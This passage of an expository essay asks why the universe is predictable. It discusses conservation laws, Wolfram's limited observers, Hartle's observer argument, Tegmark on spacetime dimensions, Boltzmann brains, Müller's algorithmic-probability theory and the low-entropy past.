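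People can also make a law symmetric by rewriting it. In the earlier example of a trillion cells, each with its own permanent elementary rule, we can redefine a cell's state to include eight extra bits that never change and that list the entries of its rule. The same law then applies everywhere, with each cell's next value given by the entry for its neighbourhood in its own eight bits. But the state has grown by 8 trillion bits, and an agent that moves to a new patch still has to discover the bits there. Froggatt and Nielsen similarly interpret parameters that vary from place to place as gravitational fields.

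Whether a law is symmetric therefore depends partly on how people write it, but the total amount an agent has to learn about the law and the local state depends much more on the world. The symmetries of physics are valuable because physicists could write symmetric laws without adding trillions of unexplained bits to the state.

### Whether conservation laws constrain other laws

Every known force conserves energy. The philosopher Marc Lange asks whether this is a constraint that any other force would also have had to obey, or only a by-product of the particular forces that exist. If it is a by-product, gravity and electromagnetism each conserve energy because of their own details, and a new force might not conserve it.

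The difference matters when agents meet something new. By 1930, physicists knew that some radioactive nuclei emit electrons with less energy than the nuclei lose. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy is conserved only on average. Wolfgang Pauli treated conservation as a constraint and proposed that an unseen particle carries away the missing energy. Experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956. But physicists had also expected the mirror image of any physical process to be equally possible, which is not true of processes involving the weak force.

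The answer seems to vary between conservation laws. According to Witten, conservation of baryon number is a by-product of which particles exist, and might not have held with a different list. Conservation of electric charge is closer to a constraint, because Maxwell's equations have no solution in which charge appears from nowhere. Any new force that acts on charged particles must conserve charge for those equations to remain true.

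Humeans have trouble with constraints because they must explain how a summary could limit the things it summarises. *Symmetries as Humean metalaws* defends the Humean view against two of Lange's challenges. It answers one by examining how Lewis's theory handles claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The other challenge concerns which properties the metalaws may mention, and the paper concedes that answering it needs additional resources.

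### Wolfram's limited observers

In *Why Does the Universe Exist?*, Wolfram combines elements of both families. He supposes that space is a huge network of abstract elements, which some rule keeps rewriting. The details are computationally irreducible, so observers with limited computing power notice only certain overall features. Wolfram claims that these features inevitably follow general relativity and quantum mechanics for almost any underlying rule, and even if the universe runs every possible rule at once.

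He assumes his Principle of Computational Equivalence, an unproved conjecture that all rules whose behaviour isn't obviously simple are equally sophisticated. He also assumes that observers experience the world as a single thread of events in time. Finally, he needs causal invariance, which means roughly that the order in which the network's parts change doesn't affect which events cause which. He suggests that causal invariance may result from the way observers construct their thread of experience.

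Wolfram's main analogy is with a gas, whose large-scale flow obeys the same equations whatever its molecules are like. But those equations don't follow from irreducibility and limited observers alone. In the 1970s, physicists studied a simulated gas whose particles move along a square grid and conserve their number and momentum. Even on large scales, it doesn't flow like a real fluid, because the flow depends on its direction relative to the grid. A version on a hexagonal grid, published in 1986, does flow like a real fluid. An observer with very little computing power could tell the two gases apart, so the large-scale law depends on the symmetry of the underlying rule.

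Other worlds are stronger counterexamples to the claim. A limited observer of a pseudorandom generator would see noise rather than relativity. An agent built from cells in the Game of Life would also have limited computing power, but it could easily discover the directions of the grid by watching gliders, which only move diagonally. Wolfram could reply that such worlds don't contain observers with a coherent thread of experience. This is doubtful for the Game of Life, since a computer there could run any program. Where the reply does work, the explanation depends on which worlds can contain observers rather than on how observers perceive them.

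## Do observers or simplicity explain a predictable world?

If worlds without regularities contain no observers, nobody should be surprised to live in a world that has them. Hartle develops this idea into an answer to Einstein. He is concerned with systems that collect information about their surroundings, use the regularities in it to update a model, and act on the model's predictions. They include people, bacteria and even thermostats. His argument has four steps:

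1. Such systems survive and multiply by exploiting regularities, as the frog does when it catches a fly.
2. They can therefore evolve only in a universe that has regularities to exploit.
3. People are such systems.
4. So the universe that people live in must have regularities, and people comprehend it by discovering them.

The second step is plausible, because an agent in a world with a random table can't even keep a memory. But nobody has worked out exactly which laws allow observers to evolve, and in *Sources of Predictability* Hartle called the question "much beyond our power to answer at present". Regularity alone isn't enough for observers to evolve. The early universe was smooth to about one part in 100,000, but it had no flies or ponds, so a system would have gained nothing by gathering information. Hartle thinks observers also need some randomness, so that they can evolve, and enough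 complexity to make information useful.

Even if every step of the argument from observers is right, it doesn't by itself explain why the universe contains observers. Everyone who tells the story of a shipwreck survived it, but that doesn't explain how they survived. We should expect a few survivors if thousands of ships sank, but if only one sank, far from land, we would want to know what saved them. Hartle replies that asking why the universe is comprehensible wrongly treats us as looking at it from outside. His point explains why we don't find ourselves in a chaotic universe, but people inside a universe can still ask why it contains anyone. The argument from observers answers that question only if there are many universes and they differ in the right ways.

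### Three dimensions of space and one of time

In *On the dimensionality of spacetime*, Tegmark (1997) asks which numbers of dimensions would allow observers if the other laws of physics stayed the same. Some versions of string theory permit spacetimes with several different numbers of dimensions.

In a space with n dimensions, gravity weakens as 1/r^(n−1), where r is the distance. A planet with a given angular momentum needs an inward force proportional to 1/r³ to stay on a circle, whatever n is. Suppose something nudges a planet one per cent closer to its star:

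| Dimensions of space | Increase in gravity | Increase in force needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 3% | The planet moves back out |
| 4 | 3% | 3% | Nothing stops it drifting further |
| 5 | 4% | 3% | The planet falls into the star |

Electrical attraction follows the same rule. Quantum mechanics doesn't make atoms stable, because a hydrogen atom in more than three dimensions has no state of lowest energy. Tegmark concludes that such worlds probably contain no stable objects.

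Tegmark conjectures that worlds with fewer than three spatial dimensions are too simple for observers, because general relativity gives no gravitational force in them and two nerves on a plane can't cross. The Game of Life is a reason to doubt this, because it is two-dimensional and people have built computers in it, partly by timing streams of gliders to cross without colliding. But Tegmark's argument is about worlds with our laws of physics, which the Game of Life doesn't have.

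His argument about time concerns prediction directly. Suppose that a world has two dimensions of space and no time, and that a field u obeys

∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = 0

Suppose u obeys Laplace's equation, u_xx + u_yy = 0, and an observer measures it along the line y = 0 to calculate it elsewhere. A measurement error that ripples with wavelength λ grows roughly as e^(2πy/λ). A ripple one millimetre long grows by a factor of about 10^27 within a centimetre, and finer ripples grow even faster, so better instruments hardly help. Changing the plus sign to a minus turns y into time and gives the ordinary wave equation, under which the ripple oscillates instead of growing. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (2021) gives the example of a bird that has to predict an insect's path to catch it, which would be impossible if tiny errors grew as they do under Laplace's equation.

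The problem returns with a second time dimension. A ripple with frequency k in space and ω in the second time dimension changes along the first time dimension, t₁, as cos(√(k² − ω²) t₁). If ω is larger than k, the square root is imaginary and the ripple grows exponentially. Tegmark therefore argues that observers could predict nothing.

Weinstein (2008), in *Multiple Time Dimensions*, calls this conclusion too hasty. Craig and Weinstein (2008), in *On determinism and well-posedness in multiple time dimensions*, prove that prediction is possible if the starting data contain no ripples with ω larger than k. This condition could be a law of nature in such a world, but it is nonlocal because it restricts how the field's values at different places can be combined. It isn't clear that a small agent measuring one patch could use it. *Negative Branes, Supergroups and the Signature of Spacetime* (2016)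 adds that nobody has proved a similar result for interacting fields, which any world with observers must have. Weinstein also leaves open what an observer in such a world would be like.

Tegmark doesn't claim to have proved that other numbers of dimensions exclude observers. Froggatt and Nielsen derive three dimensions of space in a completely different way, from what survives at low energies. *Why Do We Live in 3+1 Dimensions?* warns that if several unrelated explanations all give the right number of spacetime dimensions, that single number, four, probably contains too little information to decide between them.

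### Linde's many universes

The argument from observers depends on there being other universes, and *Why Is Our World Comprehensible?* (Linde, 2012) describes how they could arise. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded extremely fast. Linde argues that this made the part we can see very uniform but also produced an enormous number of regions far beyond it, each like a separate universe. String theory may allow about 10^500 kinds of region, with different particles and forces.

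Many of these regions would be incomprehensible. At the highest densities, space and time fluctuate so strongly that rulers would bend before anyone could measure a distance, and no record of the past would survive. Other regions collapse within about 10^-43 seconds. Observers can live only where stable structures can form and compute, so they always find themselves in a region where long-term predictions work. Linde admits that readers can easily dismiss this as "wild speculation".

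Even if all these regions exist, quantum theory, string theory and inflation apply to all of them, and the same low-energy laws hold throughout each one. Linde's summary mentions universes with "all possible laws of physics and mathematics", but his mechanism doesn't produce that much variety. The mechanism could explain why we find these particles and not others, but it doesn't explain why the world isn't run by a random table, because none of the regions is run by one.

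### More order than observers need

A frog only needs Newton's laws to hold near its pond, to within a few per cent, during its lifetime. Physicists find much more order than a frog needs. Theory and measurement of the electron's magnetism agree to about one part in a trillion. Light that left distant gas clouds ten billion years ago shows that electromagnetism had the same strength there as it has on Earth today, to within about one part in 100,000. Hartle claims only that the universe must be comprehensible "at least at the level necessary" for observers to function.

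Evolution needs more order than a single frog does. The Sun's brightness depends on roughly the seventh power of the strength of gravity, so a one per cent change in gravity would change the brightness by about seven per cent. Life probably needed gravity to stay fairly constant for four billion years, but it didn't need gravity to be constant to twelve decimal places, or the same laws to hold in other galaxies.

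The strength of this objection depends on what the other worlds are like. Suppose a world has a million cells, and the 1,000 cells around an observer follow rule 30. If every possible behaviour of the remaining 999,000 cells is equally likely, the chance that they also follow the rule for a single step is one in 2^999,000. The observer should expect noise outside the patch and, for the same reason, noise everywhere a moment later. Linde's regions avoid this result because the laws are uniform within each region, so any region with enough order for observers has it everywhere. But in that case the uniformity of the laws, rather than the need for observers, explains the extra order.

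### Boltzmann brains

In the 1890s, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann tried to explain the order around us by appealing to observers, and his explanation is open to the same objection. He had shown that entropy, roughly the logarithm of the number of microstates in a macrostate, almost always rises in an isolated system, so he needed to explain why it started low. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, describes one of his suggestions, that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and we live in a region that has briefly fluctuated away from it. Living beings could exist only in such a region, so Boltzmann thought it natural that we are in one.

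In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out a flaw in this idea that Boltzmann seems not to have noticed. The chance of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. Suppose a box contains 100 molecules and you find that ten particular ones are all in the left half. This happens by chance about once in every 1,000 times you look, but the probability that the other 90 are there too is about one in 10^27, so you would expect to find them spread throughout the box. Richard Feynman made the same point about the universe. If its order were a fluctuation, we would expect to find disorder every time we looked somewhere new, but we find more order.

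The smallest fluctuation that produces an observer might be a single brain with false memories in otherwise empty space, which cosmologists call a Boltzmann brain. Carroll estimates that making one from the faint heat of a nearly empty universe lowers the entropy by about 10^66. The expected number of Boltzmann brains is therefore practically zero in a universe as old as ours and the size of the one we can see, while at least 10^11 people have lived on Earth. If the same universe lasted e^(10^122) seconds, it would contain about e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains and, on Carroll's most generous assumptions, at most 10^124 ordinary observers.

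The standard model of cosmology may allow the universe to last that long, although Carroll argues that steadily accelerating expansion alone isn't enough to produce the brains. He says many theories of eternal inflation could produce them too, so Linde's multiverse may have the same problem.

You can't tell by observation whether you are a Boltzmann brain, because some of these brains would have exactly your memories and sensations. Carroll replies that a theory in which such brains dominate is "cognitively unstable". If it were true, your memories of the evidence for it would almost certainly be false, so you could never have good reason to believe it. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) points out that this argument may reassure us that we are ordinary observers, but theories that predict too many brains still face a problem.

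Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, prefers to reject these theories by ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that an orderly observation like yours has a probability of one in a thousand under one theory, but one in 10^30 under a second theory, in which most observers are Boltzmann brains and most of those brains see nonsense. Even if you started by favouring the second theory by a billion to one, you should now favour the first by 10^18 to one. Page concedes that such probabilities are hard to calculate. Calculating them also requires a rule for how likely you are to be each kind of observer, which physics doesn't provide.

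Both replies are good reasons not to believe that most observers are fluctuations. But they are about which theories to believe, and they don't explain why the universe is one that produces ordinary observers.

### Giving simple worlds more weight

Simplicity could explain the extra order. The argument is as follows:

1. Every world that a computer program could generate exists, or at least could have existed.
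2. Worlds have the same weights as in Solomonoff's method of prediction, so each extra bit in a world's program halves its weight.
3. Observers should expect to find themselves in worlds with a lot of weight.
4. Worlds that follow one short law everywhere have shorter programs than worlds that are orderly only around their observers.
5. A typical observer should therefore find the same short law everywhere.

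In 1997, Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out that one short program could generate all computable worlds by running every possible program in turn, a few steps at a time. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, Tegmark proposes an even broader set of worlds, in which every mathematical structure exists physically. Whether observers should expect a predictable world depends on how much weight each world gets, as well as on which worlds are included.

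Suppose one program applies rule 30 to every cell of the million-cell world, and another applies it only inside a patch and fills the rest with coin tosses. The noise doesn't lower the total weight of the second kind of world, because there are enough possible patterns of noise to make up for the tiny weight of each. The second program's extra instructions do lower it. If specifying the patch takes 40 bits and the instruction to treat it differently takes 20, adding up all the possible patches cancels the 40 bits but leaves the 20. Patchy worlds then have about a millionth of the weight of the uniform one. This reverses the result of equal weighting, though by a much smaller margin than the length of the noise suggests.

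### Müller's theorem

The physicist Markus Müller has the most carefully worked out theory of this kind. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, starts without any worlds at all. At each moment an observer is in a state, which includes everything the observer remembers and is currently sensing, written as a string of bits x. The chance that the next bit is b is

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

where P is Solomonoff's weight M from the previous discussion of random programs, adjusted so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to one. Solomonoff used these numbers to make predictions. Müller supposes that they are the actual chances of what the observer will experience next, even if the observer is an insect that can't calculate anything.

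Let μ be any rule that assigns computable probabilities to the next bit, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. Müller proves that, with probability at least 2^−K(μ),

P(b | x₁…xₙ) − μ(b | x₁…xₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

When this happens, the observer's experiences eventually look as if they came from a world that runs on the rule μ. The observer can then predict those experiences by modelling that world, as people do when they infer a tiger from a few stripes. Müller also proves that if a computable regularity has held in all of an observer's states so far, and can always continue, the chance that it fails next tends to zero. After n bits that are all 1, for example, the chance that the next is 0 is about 1/n for most values of n and higher for the rest. It is higher after exactly a million bits than after most numbers of similar size, because "stop after a million" is a short instruction.

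According to another theorem, if Bob has a high probability of seeing the sun rise tomorrow in Alice's world, then his own chance of experiencing the sunrise is nearly the same, provided his state contains enough information and he survives and remembers indefinitely. Without these conditions, what Alice sees Bob experience can differ from what Bob should expect to experience.

The results depend on strong assumptions. Müller takes observers' states as fundamental and treats the external world as emerging from them. His observers never forget anything, which he calls a deficiency in the theory. The theorem also doesn't show that a typical observer sees simple laws. For a law that takes 1,000 bits to state, it guarantees a probability of only about 10^-301. The true probability may be higher, but Müller doesn't know whether an observer is certain to end up with some computable law. An observer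 who has lived for 50 years also can't tell from the theorem whether n is large enough yet.

*Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) is a debate between McQueen, who believes in a fundamental external world, and Müller, who doesn't. In Müller's view, you are a pattern that both an ordinary observer and a Boltzmann brain represent, so you are neither of them. You can still ask what you will experience next, and in his theory more compressible futures are more likely. An ordinary next minute is therefore more likely than a sudden collapse into noise, however many Boltzmann brains the universe contains. McQueen objects to this solution to the Boltzmann brain problem and to the theory behind it. The solution depends on the assumption that algorithmic probability governs experience, which people who think that brains produce experience have little reason to accept.

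### What the weighting assumes

The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for. A computer with a built-in instruction for orderly patches would remove the 20-bit penalty in the earlier example. Switching between two universal computers changes every weight by at most a fixed factor, but that factor can be enormous. Müller accepts that no choice of computer is correct and counts as predictions only results that hold for every universal computer. He admits that the choice can make the probability of a particular next bit almost anything between zero and one. His theory therefore makes long-run predictions but gives no definite probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

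The weighting also needs a justification. Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of each length, and the weights have to add up to one, so every program beyond some length must have very little weight. But that length could be a billion bits, and below it the weights could favour complicated worlds. Müller's first reason for his choice is that the weighting uses only the structure of computation and no facts about physics. His second is that Solomonoff's method should in principle agree with our best physical theories. The second reason depends on simple laws working in our world, which the argument is supposed to explain. The first is better, but showing that the weighting is a natural choice doesn't establish that it applies to our world.

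A third problem is that the weighting favours laws that are short to state, even if their results are hard to predict. Müller explicitly ignores efficiency. The pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed therefore gets a fair amount of weight, although a small agent couldn't predict its output. Schmidhuber's later weighting penalises long running times, but it doesn't exclude the generator either, because the generator runs quickly.

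The argument from observers can help here because it excludes worlds that are simple but too unpredictable for observers to survive in. The weighting toward simplicity then makes it unlikely that order is limited to the observer's surroundings. Together the two arguments explain more than either does alone, but they still don't show that most observers in simple worlds find conserved quantities or useful macrostates. For example, a computer in the Game of Life could be an observer even though that world has no general conservation law.

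### The low-entropy beginning

Small agents also depend on a fact about the past that doesn't follow from the symmetries of the laws. The known laws work almost the same way in both directions of time, and the slight exception, in the weak force, doesn't explain why entropy rises. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) explains that the difference between past and future therefore can't come from these laws alone. The usual explanation adds the Past Hypothesis, that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

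The Ehrenfest model of two connected chambers shows why the laws aren't enough. Suppose that 30 of 40 molecules are in the left chamber. After the next step, an average of 29.5 will be there. If the model has been running forever, the average one step earlier was also 29.5, because its long-run behaviour looks the same forwards and backwards. Someone who knows only the present number should therefore conclude that the imbalance has just arisen by chance. To infer that the left chamber was fuller in the past, they need to know that the molecules started there.

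Records depend on the same kind of knowledge. A footprint is evidence of a walker only if the sand was smooth beforehand. If the universe had always been in equilibrium, nearly every apparent record would be a fluctuation. Agents predict by combining laws with records, such as last month's sightings of Mars, so they could infer neither the future nor the past. They would also have nothing to live on. Life on Earth runs on sunlight, and for each particle of light that arrives, the Earth sends about 20 lower-energy ones into space, which carry away the entropy that living things produce.

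The early universe was hot and nearly uniform. Because gravity pulls matter into clumps, this smooth state was very far from equilibrium on the scale of the universe, although it would be a high-entropy state for a gas in a bottle. A common estimate puts the entropy of the visible universe soon after the Big Bang at around 10^88, compared with the 10^122 that Carroll uses for its distant future.

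The low entropy of the universe we see is the clearest case of more order than observers need. One low-entropy galaxy would be enough for us, and a universe otherwise in equilibrium would produce one far more often than it would produce everything we see. *A Note on Boltzmann Brains* (2015) argues that, under fairly general assumptions, explaining the direction of time and avoiding Boltzmann brains are the same problem. Inflation may explain why the universe is so smooth, but Weinstein notes that it needs its own finely tuned settings.

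Another explanation, from Müller, is that if an observer's world behaves like a short program, its computation starts in a simple state, and an observer who works backwards will arrive at something like a Big Bang. But a simple state can have high entropy. If the positions and velocities of the molecules in a gas followed the digits of π, suitably scaled, a short program could describe them exactly, and the gas could still be in equilibrium. The instruction "start in a random state" is also short. A preference for short programs therefore doesn't explain why entropy was low unless something also rules out these alternatives.

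### Order as a brute fact

The world's order may be a brute fact, meaning one that has no further explanation. Durham (2020), in *Why is the universe comprehensible?*, comes close to this position. He attributes comprehensibility partly to scientists' agreement on what they are testing and how, and partly to the basic stability of the universe, which is why an experiment that measures an electron's spin doesn't return the answer "dog". Durham treats this stability as a physical principle that he can't prove, and compares it to the second law of thermodynamics.

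Every explanation above assumes some order. Linde assumes quantum theory and inflation, and Müller assumes that probabilities follow one particular mathematical pattern. Someone who accepts the world's order as a brute fact can argue for stopping one step earlier, without adding unobservable universes or making observers fundamental.

One can also deny that an orderly world is surprising. To call it improbable, you need a probability for each possible world, and we have no sample of worlds from which to estimate these probabilities. If you give every table of transitions the same probability, our world looks extremely improbable, but that assumption also makes learning impossible. If you give shorter programs higher probability, you should expect order. We can't choose between these assumptions by observing a single world.

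The main danger of this view is that people may stop looking for explanations too early. Physicists once had to accept as a bare fact that all electrons have the same mass and charge. Quantum field theory now explains this by treating every electron as a disturbance of the same field. Someone who had called it a brute fact in 1900 would have been wrong, and the low entropy of the early universe might turn out to have an explanation too. But a defender of brute facts can welcome such discoveries, because they claim only that some order will ultimately have no explanation, without specifying which facts are brute.
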